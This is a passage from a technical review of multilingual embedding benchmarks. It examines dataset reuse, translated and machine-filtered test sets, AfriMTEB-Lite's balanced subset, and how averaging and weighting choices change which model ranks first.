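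Commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere had the highest average scores in 2024, at 65.0 and 64.1, while the best open model, multilingual-e5-large, averaged 60.7. The gap was widest in retrieval. Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that this difference had not shown up in MTEB, but they didn't calculate how closely their ranking matched MTEB's. Their confidence intervals for the commercial models' average ranks also overlap with those of the best open models. Some of the datasets are very small. A Danish sentiment dataset has 150 texts, so an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

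Similar suites exist for Polish, French, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The French suite has 18 datasets, only three of them new, and the Chinese suite has 35. These suites seem to have a lasting effect on MTEB's coverage, because MMTEB incorporated several of them. MMTEB's full collection has 46 datasets for Polish, more than for any language except English, German, French and Russian. It has 27 for Portuguese, which has about five times as many speakers as Polish but had no comparable suite before MTEB-BR.

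### Several tests from one source

A suite built from public data often contains fewer independent tests than datasets. The 37 datasets in AfriMTEB's table come from at most 27 sources. Five use the FLORES translations, three come from MasakhaNEWS, and three come from MIRACL, a multilingual search dataset.

Stekel measured how much reusing source data affects model rankings in MTEB-BR. Models ranked almost identically on its retrieval and reranking datasets from Quati, a collection of Portuguese web pages (correlation 0.97). After Stekel removed four datasets that reused another's source, the overall ranking stayed much the same, though three of the top ten models changed. A suite with fewer datasets would be more sensitive to reuse.

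Reusing the same sources can also narrow the subject matter. Six of the 22 Portuguese datasets in MTEB-BR consist of legal and regulatory texts, and three of those six use decisions of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Institutions publish such texts freely and keep them well organized. AfriMTEB leans towards formal writing and news for much the same reason. MTEB-BR has no conversations or product reviews, so its ranking is less useful for choosing a model for a shop's website or a support chatbot.

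### Old labels and public texts

Converted datasets keep the errors of the originals. To look for doubtful labels in four of the Portuguese datasets, Stekel identified test items that strong models tended to get wrong and weak models tended to get right. These made up between 11% and 30% of the items the method could assess, but not all of them are mistakes. The worst cases in a dataset of Instagram comments were mainly borderline examples of hate speech, on which people could reasonably disagree. Checking the doubtful labels would take new human labeling, an expense that reusing datasets was supposed to avoid.

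Public texts are also likely to be in models' training data. Stekel names the Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and scientific abstract datasets as the most exposed. Stack Overflow publishes its topic tags alongside its questions, so a model may have seen both the text and the label. MTEB's zero-shot score, which relies on developers' reports, wouldn't reveal this. Newer or private texts would avoid the problem, but they rarely come with ready-made labels.

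### Comparing one suite with another

Average scores from separate suites, like average scores in separate languages, are hard to compare. Multilingual-e5-large-instruct averaged 78.9 on SEA-BED and 61.3 on AfriMTEB, but the two suites share few datasets. Suites also combine scores differently. AfriMTEB averages over languages first, while MTEB-BR gives every dataset the same weight.

Test settings differ too. MTEB-BR scores pair classification by accuracy, whereas MTEB uses average precision, and it cuts off every text at 512 tokens. On a dataset of tax questions with long documents, raising that limit to 2,048 tokens improved one model's score by nearly a quarter.

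Ranks are somewhat easier to compare than scores if the suites tested the same models. The table shows two models that all three recent suites tested.

| Suite | Models tested | Rank of multilingual-e5-large-instruct | Rank of Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMTEB | 15 | 2 | 11 |
| SEA-BED | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| MTEB-BR | 93 | 19 | 2 |

The smaller e5 model ranks higher on the two suites with many poorly supported languages, while the Qwen model ranks higher in Portuguese, which has plenty of training text. This fits MMTEB's finding that large models built from language models do relatively worse in languages with fewer speakers. But the suites also differ in task categories and subject matter, so the ranks alone can't prove that language is the cause. Proving it would require the same test in each language, which public datasets seldom provide unless someone has translated it.

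## Can translated or machine-generated tests cover the remaining languages?

Translation is the quickest way to fill a coverage gap. A labelled English dataset can become a test in any language that a person or system can translate it into, and the labels carry over. Pham, Luu and colleagues (2025) translated 41 English datasets into Vietnamese for *VN-MTEB*, including 15 for retrieval and five for clustering, while MMTEB's full collection has only 18 Vietnamese datasets. Translation can also give every language the same items, which native datasets seldom do.

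Translation can introduce errors, such as a mistranslated technical term that makes the original label wrong. Even correct translations tend to keep traces of the source language in their phrasing, which linguists call translationese. The subject matter can also be foreign to speakers of the target language. For example, VN-MTEB includes a Vietnamese passage listing Amtrak stations near Buena Park, California, which few people in Vietnam would search for. A model trained on translated text may also do better on translated tests than on text originally written in the language.

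Much of the evidence for these concerns comes from outside embedding research. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reviews several such studies. Plaza Ortiz and colleagues examined language models' answers to a Spanish translation of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and traced a significant share of the errors to the translation. Zhang and Toral found that translated test sets raised people's ratings of translation systems and could change the systems' ranking.

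The Scandinavian benchmark gives a rough idea of how much automatic translation can lower scores. Enevoldsen and colleagues translated its texts into English with M2M100, a 2020 model, and embedded the translations with the English version of E5-large. The average score was 47.7, compared with 60.7 for the multilingual version on the original texts, and the retrieval score was 43.4, compared with 69.1. Differences between the two versions of E5 may explain part of the gap, and newer translation systems make fewer mistakes.

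### Which translations benchmarks accept

| Benchmark | Policy |
|---|---|
| MTEB(Multilingual) | Excludes machine translations but accepts human ones |
| Scandinavian benchmark | Adds no translations but keeps two translated datasets from MTEB |
| MTEB-BR | Accepts only texts that originated in Portuguese |
| SEA-BED | Accepts both kinds if native speakers approve the text and labels |
| VN-MTEB | Consists entirely of machine translations that passed automatic checks |

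MMTEB's rule depends on who translated the text, but the topics are just as foreign when the translator is human. Enevoldsen and colleagues list this among their benchmark's limitations as "English leakage". Besides bias, they worry that developers might raise their scores by training on more English or translated text instead of native text.

The Scandinavian team left out new translations for a similar reason. Developers often train multilingual models on parallel or translated text, so translated tests could exaggerate how good those models are. In 2024 the team called this effect plausible but not conclusively shown.

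### Do translated tests favour models trained on translations?

Stekel tested part of this hypothesis in 2026 with mMARCO, a machine translation of the English search dataset MS MARCO. The Portuguese sample had 150 queries and 30,000 passages. Stekel compared the ranks of 71 open models on this sample with their ranks on native Portuguese retrieval datasets.

| Declared training data | Average change in rank on the translated test |
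|---|---|
| Translated mMARCO, including the Portuguese part | 6.2 places higher |
| English MS MARCO | 1.2 places higher |
| Neither | 3.2 places lower |

Models trained on the translation gained five more places than models trained on the English original. Both versions contain the same queries and passages, so subject matter can't explain the difference. But the first group had trained on Portuguese text from the test's own dataset, so the result may show only the usual benefit of training on a benchmark's training data. It doesn't show that training on unrelated translations would help. Testing that would require training two copies of one model, one on native Portuguese and the other on translated text from a different source.

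Despite this bias, the translated and native rankings had a correlation of 0.84, well above the 0.53 average for pairs of MTEB-BR's own datasets, although many of those pairs mix task categories.

Training on translated text is likely to become more common. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of machine-translated training text in 36 languages. The researchers found that on most of the benchmarks they checked, test items had more of these translated documents than native web documents among their nearest neighbours. They warn that this isn't a causal test and that shared subject matter could produce the same pattern. Ponwitayarat and colleagues recommend machine translation as the fastest and cheapest way to get more training data for Southeast Asian languages. If developers follow that advice, tests produced by the same translation systems will become harder to interpret.

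### How VN-MTEB filtered its translations

The Vietnamese pipeline uses four models:

1. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, selects the English texts in each source dataset.
2. Aya-23-35B, a larger language model, translates them into Vietnamese.
3. The small model checks that each translation is entirely in Vietnamese.
4. The embedding model gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct compares each translation with its original. The pipeline discards any pair with a similarity below 0.8.
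5. A 70-billion-parameter language model built for Southeast Asia scores the remaining translations for grammar, names, numbers and links, fluency, and meaning. The pipeline discards those below a set threshold.

Pham and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold by comparing 500 correct translations from FLORES with unrelated and contradictory sentences that bilingual experts had selected. They designed the pipeline to need no human review of the translations. For BEIR-PL, a Polish translation of English retrieval datasets, a linguist and a researcher assessed 100 random query-passage pairs. A check of this size takes little work and can reveal systematic errors.

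On average, the filters rejected about a third of each dataset.

| Task category | Datasets | Average share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 5 | 72% |
| Classification | 12 | 70% |
| Pair classification | 3 | 67% |
| Retrieval | 15 | 66% |
| Reranking | 3 | 65% |
| STS | 3 | 53% |

The share kept ranged from 95% for a set of banking requests to 33% for a reranking dataset of scientific papers. Texts that are hard to translate drop out, so the remaining data is not a random sample of the original. Some datasets also became very small. A biomedical STS dataset shrank from 100 pairs to 47, and at that size a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.88.

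The language model that judges fluency may be biased towards translationese. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) found that language models usually preferred machine-translated sentences to human ones. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) offers a way to measure this bias. The judge is given a human-written answer and a version machine-translated into another language and back, and compares the two in both orders. The bias is measured as the share of consistent verdicts that favour the machine version. Running the same check on VN-MTEB's judge would show how far to trust its fluency scores.

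Another problem is that the embedding model used as a filter, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, is also ranked. Among 18 models, it came third by category mean (65.8), behind multilingual-e5-large-instruct (68.0) and e5-mistral-7b-instruct (67.7). By dataset mean, it would tie for first with multilingual-e5-large-instruct at 60.5. It led retrieval by 4 points, and a smaller model from the same family came second. The filter could have raised its scores by removing texts whose translations it placed far from the originals, since those probably include texts it represents badly. The model may simply be good at retrieval, but filtering with a model outside the ranking would have avoided this doubt.

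Pham and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to score higher, but the largest, bge-multilingual-gemma2, came 13th. It scored 20.5 in retrieval, half the score of multilingual-e5-large-instruct. In SEA-BED's Vietnamese results, the same model was within 0.3 points of first place. A faulty setting, such as a missing prompt, seems a more likely cause of its low scores in Pham and colleagues' results than translation.

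The ranking also includes four models built for Vietnamese, and the best of them came eighth. They may be weaker, but a test made of translated English gives them little chance to benefit from knowing Vietnamese topics and style. SEA-BED's Vietnamese datasets are mostly human-crafted, but it didn't test these four models, so its results can't show whether they are weaker. Six other models were tested on both benchmarks, and their two Vietnamese rankings are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09, or 0.30 without bge-multilingual-gemma2). Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, especially as the benchmarks have different mixes of task categories.

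### Human and machine translation compared

SEA-BED's appendix compares two translations of the same English STS datasets, one by Google's translation system and one by native speakers. The table summarises the results for 17 models.

| | Thai | Burmese |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, machine translation | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Average score, human translation | 72.8 | 67.7 |
| Average change per model, up or down | 0.6 | 1.5 |
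| Largest change | 3.8 (voyage-3) | 4.1 (Sailor2) |
| Correlation between the two rankings | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Best model, machine translation | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | jina-embeddings-v3 |
| Best model, human translation | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |

The choice of translation hardly affected the Thai scores, although voyage-3 is an exception to the paper's statement that all differences were below 2 points. The choice mattered more in Burmese, where Google's output sometimes contained Thai words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked sixth on the machine translation and first on the human one. Ponwitayarat and colleagues conclude that people should still create the test data for under-represented languages.

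However, the two versions may not be independent. According to one passage, the new datasets are Google translations that people checked, but according to another, native speakers did the translating. Several Thai scores differ by 0.02 points or less, which would be surprising if the texts had been translated separately. If the translators mostly corrected Google's output, the comparison shows that light editing changes little, but not that machine translation is as good as human translation from scratch. Both versions were also translated from English, so neither shows how models handle text originally written in Thai or Burmese.

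In the appendix, Ponwitayarat and colleagues also split the whole benchmark into human-crafted and machine-generated datasets, and report that machine-generated data almost always lower scores. This is true of the top five models, but nine of the 17 average higher on the machine-generated datasets. The two groups contain different tests, so their averages aren't directly comparable. For instance, the models score higher on the machine-generated Indonesian STS dataset than on the human-crafted one, but in Indonesian classification they average 81 on the human-crafted datasets and 68 on the machine-generated ones. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effect of machine generation.

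### ALEE: changing the English instead

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer method, which takes English sentences that already have translations and makes a small change to the English. An embedding model then has to recognise which English version matches the translation. This requires no new translations and no labels written in the target language.

For example, "The doctor believes the treatment works" has a translation in Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland. The altered sentence, or foil, is "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". If $f$ is the embedding model, $t$ the Sursilvan sentence, $e$ the original English and $e'$ the foil, the model passes if

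$$\cos(f(t), f(e)) > \cos(f(t), f(e'))$$

The score is the share of such comparisons that the model gets right, averaged over four types of change. Random guessing scores 50%.

To make a foil, a parser converts the English sentence into a graph of its meaning, which records who does what to whom. A program edits the graph, and a generator turns it back into a sentence. The edit negates a statement, swaps the doer and the receiver of an action, or replaces a word with its opposite or with a more general term, such as "bird" for "penguin". In longer texts, the program changes only one sentence.

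An inference model then rejects foils that are too close to the original, either because each sentence follows from the other or because the model gives entailment in either direction a probability above 0.8. This filter fits badly with the fourth type of change, since a statement about a penguin normally implies one about a bird. The researchers say the rule worked best in practice, but the surviving foils of this type may be unusual. The researchers also checked 200 pairs from each of three collections by hand and judged at least 99% valid.

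The three collections are FLORES (200 languages), WMT24++ (61, including six written forms of Romansh) and BOUQuET (275). Linguists wrote BOUQuET's texts in eight languages, so its content depends less on English than that of FLORES. All three still need a translation into each language, but researchers can generate new foils at any time, which makes it harder for developers to train on the exact test.

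Of the 17 models, multilingual-e5-large-instruct had the highest average over the three collections, at 88.2%, followed by LaBSE at 87.9%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B came sixth with 80.1%, and its 0.6B version came last with 69.1%. Scores on BOUQuET were about 16% lower for paragraphs than for sentences, although each foil differs from its original in only one sentence. Models scored higher on languages with more text in a large web collection, with a correlation of 0.77 on FLORES and 0.73 on BOUQuET.

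These results also cast doubt on embedding models as translation filters. Even the best model scored the foil higher about 12% of the time, so a similarity check like VN-MTEB's could let through a translation that drops a "not".

### What ALEE agrees with

Michail and colleagues don't report how well ALEE scores correlate with MTEB scores, but the published scores allow a partial comparison. LaBSE ranks second of 17 models on ALEE and ranked eighth of 12 on MMTEB's multilingual suite in 2025. Eight of the models tested on ALEE also appear in SEA-BED. The table shows how closely their order on ALEE matches their order in six of SEA-BED's task categories.

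| SEA-BED task category | Rank correlation with ALEE |
|---|---|
| Bitext mining | 0.93 |
| Classification | 0.48 |
| STS | 0.38 |
| Clustering | 0.31 |
| Pair classification | 0.14 |
| Retrieval | 0.12 |

With eight models, a correlation below about 0.74 could easily be chance, so bitext mining is the only task whose scores clearly agree with ALEE's. This makes sense because ALEE is close to a bitext test with two very similar candidates. LaBSE, designed to match translations, scores 87 in SEA-BED's bitext mining but only 54 in retrieval, where multilingual-e5-large-instruct scores 77. LaBSE's ALEE result is therefore probably a poor reason to choose it for a search engine.

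ALEE can't replace tests of retrieval, reranking, clustering or classification, and unlike an ordinary STS dataset, it never compares two texts in the target language. It therefore adds a harder test in the area where small languages already have most of their data. Anyone with the Bible verses could in principle extend it to hundreds more languages, but that wouldn't close their gaps in other categories.

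### Detecting failures, ranking models and comparing languages

Translated tests are most reliable for detecting failures. In SEA-BED's comparison, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 82 on the English STS datasets and about 55 on both Burmese translations. Poor translation can't be the main cause, because the drop is far larger than any difference between the two translations, and jina-embeddings-v3 scored about 76 on the same Burmese texts. A high score is weaker evidence of quality, because a model that handles translated sentences may still fail on slang or local topics.

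Within one language, a translated test can separate strong models from weak ones, but it does not reliably show which of several similar models is best. In Burmese, the top-ranked model changed depending on the translator. In Portuguese, training on the translated dataset moved models up by about six places, so rankings should exclude models trained on it.

Comparing languages fairly requires the same items in every language and translations of similar quality. Automatic filtering makes the first condition harder to meet because it can remove different items in each language. If Thai and Vietnamese pipelines each kept 53% of the STS pairs independently, only 28% would remain in both. The overlap would probably be larger in practice, since some sentences are hard to translate into any language, but a fair comparison would still have to use only the shared pairs. Speakers of each language would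 also need to check a sample of the translations for quality. ALEE meets the first condition more easily because it uses the same English foils for every language in a collection, but its scores compare only how well each language aligns with English.

A small native dataset can show whether models rank the same way on native text as on translated text, as Stekel's did for Portuguese. Most of the 798 languages with a single dataset have no native dataset to check against, and automatic translation is likely to be least reliable in those languages. For them, a machine-translated test could at best flag a serious failure, and only if at least one model did well enough to show the translation was usable.

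## Can balanced subsets make comparisons fair without new data?

A balanced subset keeps only languages and datasets that together leave few or no gaps in coverage, so every language gets nearly the same tests. This removes much of the effect of uneven coverage on average scores without requiring new data. However, the choice of which languages and datasets to drop can change which model ranks first, as happened with AfriMTEB-Lite, the smaller version of the African suite.

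### Nine languages and twelve scores

Uemura and colleagues chose nine languages for Lite: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Oromo, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. With a few exceptions, they kept only datasets that cover all nine. This left 13 datasets and 12 scores per model, because two news datasets share one score. MasakhaNEWS provides that score for seven languages and KinNews for Kinyarwanda, while Zulu has no news score. The sentiment dataset also lacks Xhosa and Zulu, although the paper's description of Lite mentions only the missing Zulu news. Lite has results for 105 of the 108 combinations of language and score.

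The three blanks make little difference to the comparison between models. Dropping either the sentiment and news scores or Xhosa and Zulu would remove the blanks, and neither change alters the order of the top three models.

Missing scores matter more in comparisons between languages. Multilingual-e5-large-instruct averages 63.7 in Xhosa and 62.7 in Igbo, but the Igbo average includes a sentiment score of 49.5, and Xhosa has no sentiment score. Without that score, Igbo leads 63.9 to 63.7. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests language models on 14 games in 30 languages, found a larger effect of the same kind. Chinese has results for only 13 games, which raises its average by two to six points relative to the other languages.

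Even complete coverage doesn't make the tests equally hard across languages. Only some of Lite's datasets are parallel, and the sentiment and news texts differ between languages. The e5 model scores 68.6 on Hausa sentiment and 35.8 on Oromo sentiment, possibly because the Oromo tweets are harder to classify.

Not every small benchmark is balanced. MTEB's documentation describes JMTEB-lite, a Japanese suite, as running about five times faster because it shrinks six large datasets. Shrinking these datasets doesn't fill gaps in language or task coverage.

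### Why a different model wins

On the full African suite, multilingual-e5-large-instruct beats Google's Gemini Embedding 001 by 61.3 to 60.6. On Lite, Gemini wins by 63.1 to 62.0.

A lower weight for bitext mining can't explain the reversal, because Lite gives it a slightly larger share of the average than the full suite does (two of 12 scores, compared with one of eight categories). The e5 model does have its largest lead in bitext mining, and without that category Gemini would also win on the full suite, by 59.0 to 57.8.

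The next table compares the models on the six task categories that both suites include, weighting each category equally. A positive lead means the e5 model is ahead.

| Task category | e5, full | Gemini, full | e5's lead, full | e5, Lite | Gemini, Lite | e5's lead, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitext mining | 85.8 | 72.2 | 13.6 | 91.5 | 86.2 | 5.3 |
| Classification | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 57.7 | 59.4 | −1.7 |
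| Clustering | 61.9 | 52.7 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 34.6 | 9.3 |
| Multilabel classification | 28.6 | 32.7 | −4.1 | 31.5 | 35.5 | −4.0 |
| Pair classification | 63.8 | 71.6 | −7.8 | 64.5 | 75.3 | −10.8 |
| Retrieval | 74.1 | 77.5 | −3.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 | −7.9 |
| Mean | 60.7 | 59.5 | 1.2 | 60.8 | 62.4 | −1.6 |

The winner still changes even though the categories and their weights are now the same, so the cause must be the scores within the categories. Almost half of the swing comes from bitext mining, where the e5 model's lead shrinks from 13.6 points to 5.3. Another quarter comes from retrieval, where Gemini's lead more than doubles.

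Adjusting for the other differences between the suites helps the e5 model. Dropping STS and reranking, which Lite lacks, raises the e5 model's lead on the full suite from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Averaging Lite's 12 scores instead of its six category averages cuts Gemini's lead there from 1.6 to 1.1 points.

Both the languages and the datasets changed within these categories, so the published averages can't fully separate the two effects. For bitext mining, Lite keeps FLORES and NTREX, a collection of translated news, but drops Bible verses, film reviews and Tatoeba sentences. It also keeps only nine of the languages.

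The scores for individual languages suggest that both changes matter. On FLORES, the e5 model leads Gemini by 1.3 points in Amharic but 10.7 in Oromo, the language in which Gemini scores lowest. If Gemini is similarly weak in many of the 50 languages that Lite leaves out, removing them would shrink the gap. The choice of dataset also affects the gap. Over the same nine languages, the e5 model leads by 3.3 points on FLORES and 7.3 on NTREX.

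Both suites use the same emotion dataset for multilabel classification, so only the languages changed. Reducing its African languages from 14 to nine left the gap almost unchanged. A similar check for bitext mining would compare the models on FLORES alone, first in all the African languages it covers and then in Lite's nine.

Neither lead is large enough to establish which model is better. On Lite, the difference between the models ranges from 10.8 points in Gemini's favour to 9.3 in the e5 model's. If the 12 scores were a random sample of possible tests, a 95% confidence interval for Gemini's average lead would run from about −3 to 5 points. The interval for the e5 model's lead on the full suite is wider, from about −5 to 7. The models are therefore nearly tied on both suites, but a leaderboard that shows only ranks would make the change of winner look like a contradiction.

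### What Lite leaves out

Lite covers nine languages instead of 59. A model could get worse in the other 50 without losing any points on Lite. The nine are among the African languages with the most labelled data, because including a language with few datasets would have meant dropping most of the tests. Balanced subsets tend to exclude the languages that most need testing.

STS and reranking disappear entirely, because neither has data for all nine languages.

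Five of the 12 scores come from FLORES text. One is for bitext mining, one is for Belebele retrieval, and three are from SIB-200 (two classification, one clustering). *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023) reports that its questions draw on only 488 distinct passages. These parallel texts are Lite's best material for comparing languages, but the five scores overlap in source text, which makes them weaker evidence about models.

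Lite's ranking depends heavily on them, as this table shows. AfriE5 is the African model that Uemura and colleagues trained.

| Scores included | AfriE5 | Gemini | multilingual-e5-large-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| Five from FLORES text | 62.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| Seven others | 64.4 | 66.4 | 62.9 |
| Seven others, plus one average for the FLORES group | 64.2 | 65.4 | 62.6 |

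AfriE5 ranks first on all 12 scores, but Gemini would be first if the FLORES group counted as a single dataset.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes a less drastic way to handle such overlap. The benchmark's designer maps the datasets as points, with similar ones closer together, and calculates weights from their positions. Near-duplicates share weight, so adding another doesn't distort the average.

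The result depends on what counts as similar. Lite's five FLORES scores are closely related in source text, but they rank models differently. Gemini leads the e5 model by 7.9 points on Belebele and trails it by 9.3 on SIB-200 clustering. Counting all five as one dataset therefore probably gives them too little weight, while counting each one fully probably gives them too much.

### AfriE5 and its training languages

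AfriE5 is multilingual-e5-large-instruct further trained on the nine languages that Lite covers. Uemura and colleagues machine-translated English inference data into those languages and kept about 60,000 pairs that passed an automatic quality check. Each example appears in all four combinations of English and the African language for its two sentences, to train the model to match meaning across languages. AfriE5 is also trained to match scores from a reranking model.

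AfriE5 averages 63.7 on Lite and 62.4 on the full suite, so some of the improvement carries over to the larger set of languages. Uemura and colleagues bootstrapped the differences between AfriE5's scores and the original e5 model's to test whether the improvement was real.

| Suite | What gets equal weight | AfriE5's gain over the e5 model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Each of the 12 scores | 1.62 | 0.79 to 2.57 |
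| Lite | Each of the 105 results for one language | 1.59 | 1.17 to 2.02 |
| Full | Each of the eight categories | 1.07 | 0.08 to 2.15 |
| Full | Each of the 391 individual results | 0.29 | −0.22 to 0.76 |

The two ways of averaging give almost the same answer on Lite, but on the full suite only one shows a statistically significant gain. Half of the 391 results are in classification, where AfriE5 does slightly worse than the original. The main practical benefit of a balanced subset is that readers don't have to wonder whether the conclusion depends on how the scores were averaged.

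AfriE5's gains are uneven. Its largest gain on Lite is 4.5 points on AfriXNLI, which tests inference, the skill that its training data also targets. According to the paper's text, nine of the 12 gains are significant, but its table supports only eight. On FLORES bitext mining, AfriE5 loses 0.17 points, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. On the full suite, four of eight categories improve significantly: retrieval, reranking, pair classification and multilabel classification. The reranking result is based on only two languages, so the bootstrap had very little data to resample.

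None of these tests compares AfriE5 with Gemini. The abstract of the conference paper, published in March 2026, says that AfriE5 outperforms Gemini, while another version calls it "competitive with" Gemini. The second wording fits the evidence better, for several reasons:

- AfriE5's lead on Lite is about half a point. It has the highest average in six of the nine languages, but without Oromo its average lead across languages would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 points.
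- Its lead on the full suite, 1.7 points, almost vanishes without bitext mining (59.1 to 59.0).
- Uemura and colleagues used Lite to compare training settings, and the final model uses the quality threshold that scored best there. The next-best threshold scored 0.6 points lower, so choosing settings this way could account for a lead as small as the one over Gemini.

Random variation in training seems to matter less. Three further training runs with different random seeds scored 63.5 or 63.6 on Lite.

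Lite would be a better test of AfriE5 if its nine languages were different from the nine used to train the model. A comparison on only the other 50 languages in the full suite would show how much of the improvement carries over to them.

### Averaging over languages first

Instead of dropping languages, a benchmark can keep all its data and combine the scores differently. For the full African suite, Uemura and colleagues average over languages within each dataset before averaging over datasets and categories. They say this prevents any one task or language from dominating the overall score.

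It stops a dataset from gaining weight just because it covers more languages. But it gives equal weight to the languages within a dataset and to the categories, which favours languages in categories that cover few languages. Swahili and Yoruba are the only two languages in reranking, so each accounts for a sixteenth of the overall score through that category alone. If 59 languages shared the bitext mining category equally, each would account for about 0.2% of the overall score through it, or roughly a thirtieth as much.

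Pooling all the results gives the most weight to whatever has the most tests. Lin and colleagues average over 208 evaluations in 18 languages, so English, with 41 evaluations, has about 20 times the weight of Malay, with two. Averaging the 18 language scores instead would give each language the same weight.

The order of averaging makes no difference in a complete grid, and Lite is nearly complete, with only three blanks. Because of those blanks, the e5 model scores 62.0 when averaging by dataset first and 62.2 when averaging by language first.

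### Weighting languages by their speakers

Equal weights treat a language with a million speakers like one with a hundred million. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, propose a formula that lets analysts choose how much speaker numbers count. If language $l$ has $n_l$ speakers, its weight is

$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}}$$

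and the overall score is

$$M_\tau = \sum_l d_l^{(\tau)} u_l$$

where $u_l$ is performance in the language divided by the best possible performance. With $\tau = 1$, every speaker counts equally, and with $\tau = 0$, every language does. For two languages with 100 million and 1 million speakers, the larger one gets 99% of the weight at $\tau = 1$, 91% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 50% at $\tau = 0$.

The choice of $\tau$ determines which improvements count most. Blasi and colleagues found that a high $\tau$ favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current technology already serves fairly well. Intermediate values favour large but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and values near zero favour small languages such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

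*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, uses $\tau = 1$ because it aims to measure the benefit to all speakers. *GlobalBench* (2023) reports results for both $\tau = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, along with a separate measure of how evenly performance is spread across languages.

Weighting by number of speakers assumes that need is proportional to the number of speakers and that benefit is proportional to test score. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between score and benefit may be more complicated. MTEB's metrics also make the second assumption difficult to apply, because a classification score of 50 can be no better than random guessing but would still count as half of the possible benefit.

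The formula also can't make up for missing tests. If a language with 50 million speakers has a single bitext dataset, speaker weighting gives that dataset a great deal of influence but doesn't make it better evidence. Scoring a language with no dataset as zero would lower every model's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

Weighting Lite's nine languages by rough speaker numbers instead of equally hardly changes Gemini's lead over the e5 model, which stays at about one point. Gemini gains from its strong results in Hausa, but its lead in Swahili, the other very large language, is almost zero.

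### Weighting by intended use

A company choosing a model for search has little reason to care about clustering. It can give retrieval all the weight or split it among the categories it needs.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shows how to display many such choices at once. For an image benchmark with three categories, it draws a triangle in which each point represents one set of category weights. The colour at each point shows which model wins with those weights. A model that wins over most of the triangle is a safer pick than one that wins only in a corner.

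In the African results, the e5 model's overall lead over Gemini depends on the weight given to bitext mining. If the other seven categories on the full suite share the remaining weight equally, the e5 model leads whenever bitext mining counts for more than about 8% of the total. Weighting all eight categories equally gives it 12.5%. The overall lead is therefore not relevant to a user who never matches translations.

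Even with the right weights, the comparison still depends on the choice of datasets. For a system that combines search and clustering, the e5 model wins if clustering has more than 27% of the weight on the full suite, or more than 46% on Lite. A user who gives search 70% of the weight and clustering 30% would choose e5 based on the full suite but a different model based on Lite.

Custom weights favour users who know what they need and can find suitable datasets. They can also favour developers, who may look at the results and then advertise the weights that put their model on top. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies a leaderboard where people submit models and request weights after seeing earlier results. In the paper, a leaderboard is valid if the reported score of the best model so far remains accurate for any allowed weights. Without this requirement, repeated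 choices could exploit chance features of the test data. Publishing the weights before the results would limit this problem.

Anyone who uses custom weights can also test how much the weights affect the ranking. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index that ranks languages by their digital resources, repeated its ranking with 1,000 random sets of weights. The average correlation with the original ranking was 0.989. But with equal weights, the order within one group of 20 languages had a correlation of only 0.22 with the original. A leaderboard should therefore also report the range of ranks each model receives under different weights.

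### Showing the table behind the average

The safest way to report uneven results is to show each language and category separately, with the number of datasets. The next table does this for three of Lite's languages. Each cell gives the e5 model's score, then Gemini's, then the number of datasets in brackets.

| Task category | Hausa | Oromo | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitext mining | 93.2 / 89.1 (2) | 81.2 / 71.7 (2) | 93.9 / 90.3 (2) |
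| Classification | 61.8 / 64.7 (6) | 50.3 / 49.9 (6) | 54.2 / 54.7 (4) |
| Clustering | 44.5 / 40.9 (1) | 30.5 / 20.9 (1) | 45.0 / 35.7 (1) |
| Multilabel classification | 27.0 / 36.0 (1) | 30.4 / 30.8 (1) | 37.1 / 40.6 (1) |
| Pair classification | 63.5 / 78.6 (1) | 63.0 / 66.8 (1) | 63.7 / 73.4 (1) |
| Retrieval | 77.5 / 86.5 (1) | 66.3 / 68.2 (1) | 78.0 / 86.6 (1) |
| STS | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) |
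| Reranking | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) |

The e5 model is better at bitext mining and clustering in all three languages, and Gemini is better at retrieval. This breakdown by task is more useful to someone building a search engine than either model's overall rank. The table also shows that most of these comparisons use only one dataset each, and that Zulu's classification average covers fewer datasets than those of the other two languages.

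Such a table requires few assumptions about what users need, and it doesn't favour any model. But a full version for MTEB's multilingual suite would have more than 9,000 cells per model, most of them empty, so users would need a way to filter it. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), a leaderboard for language models, lists languages by number of speakers and recalculates the model ranking for whichever languages the user selects. Users can also filter its datasets by whether people or machines translated them.

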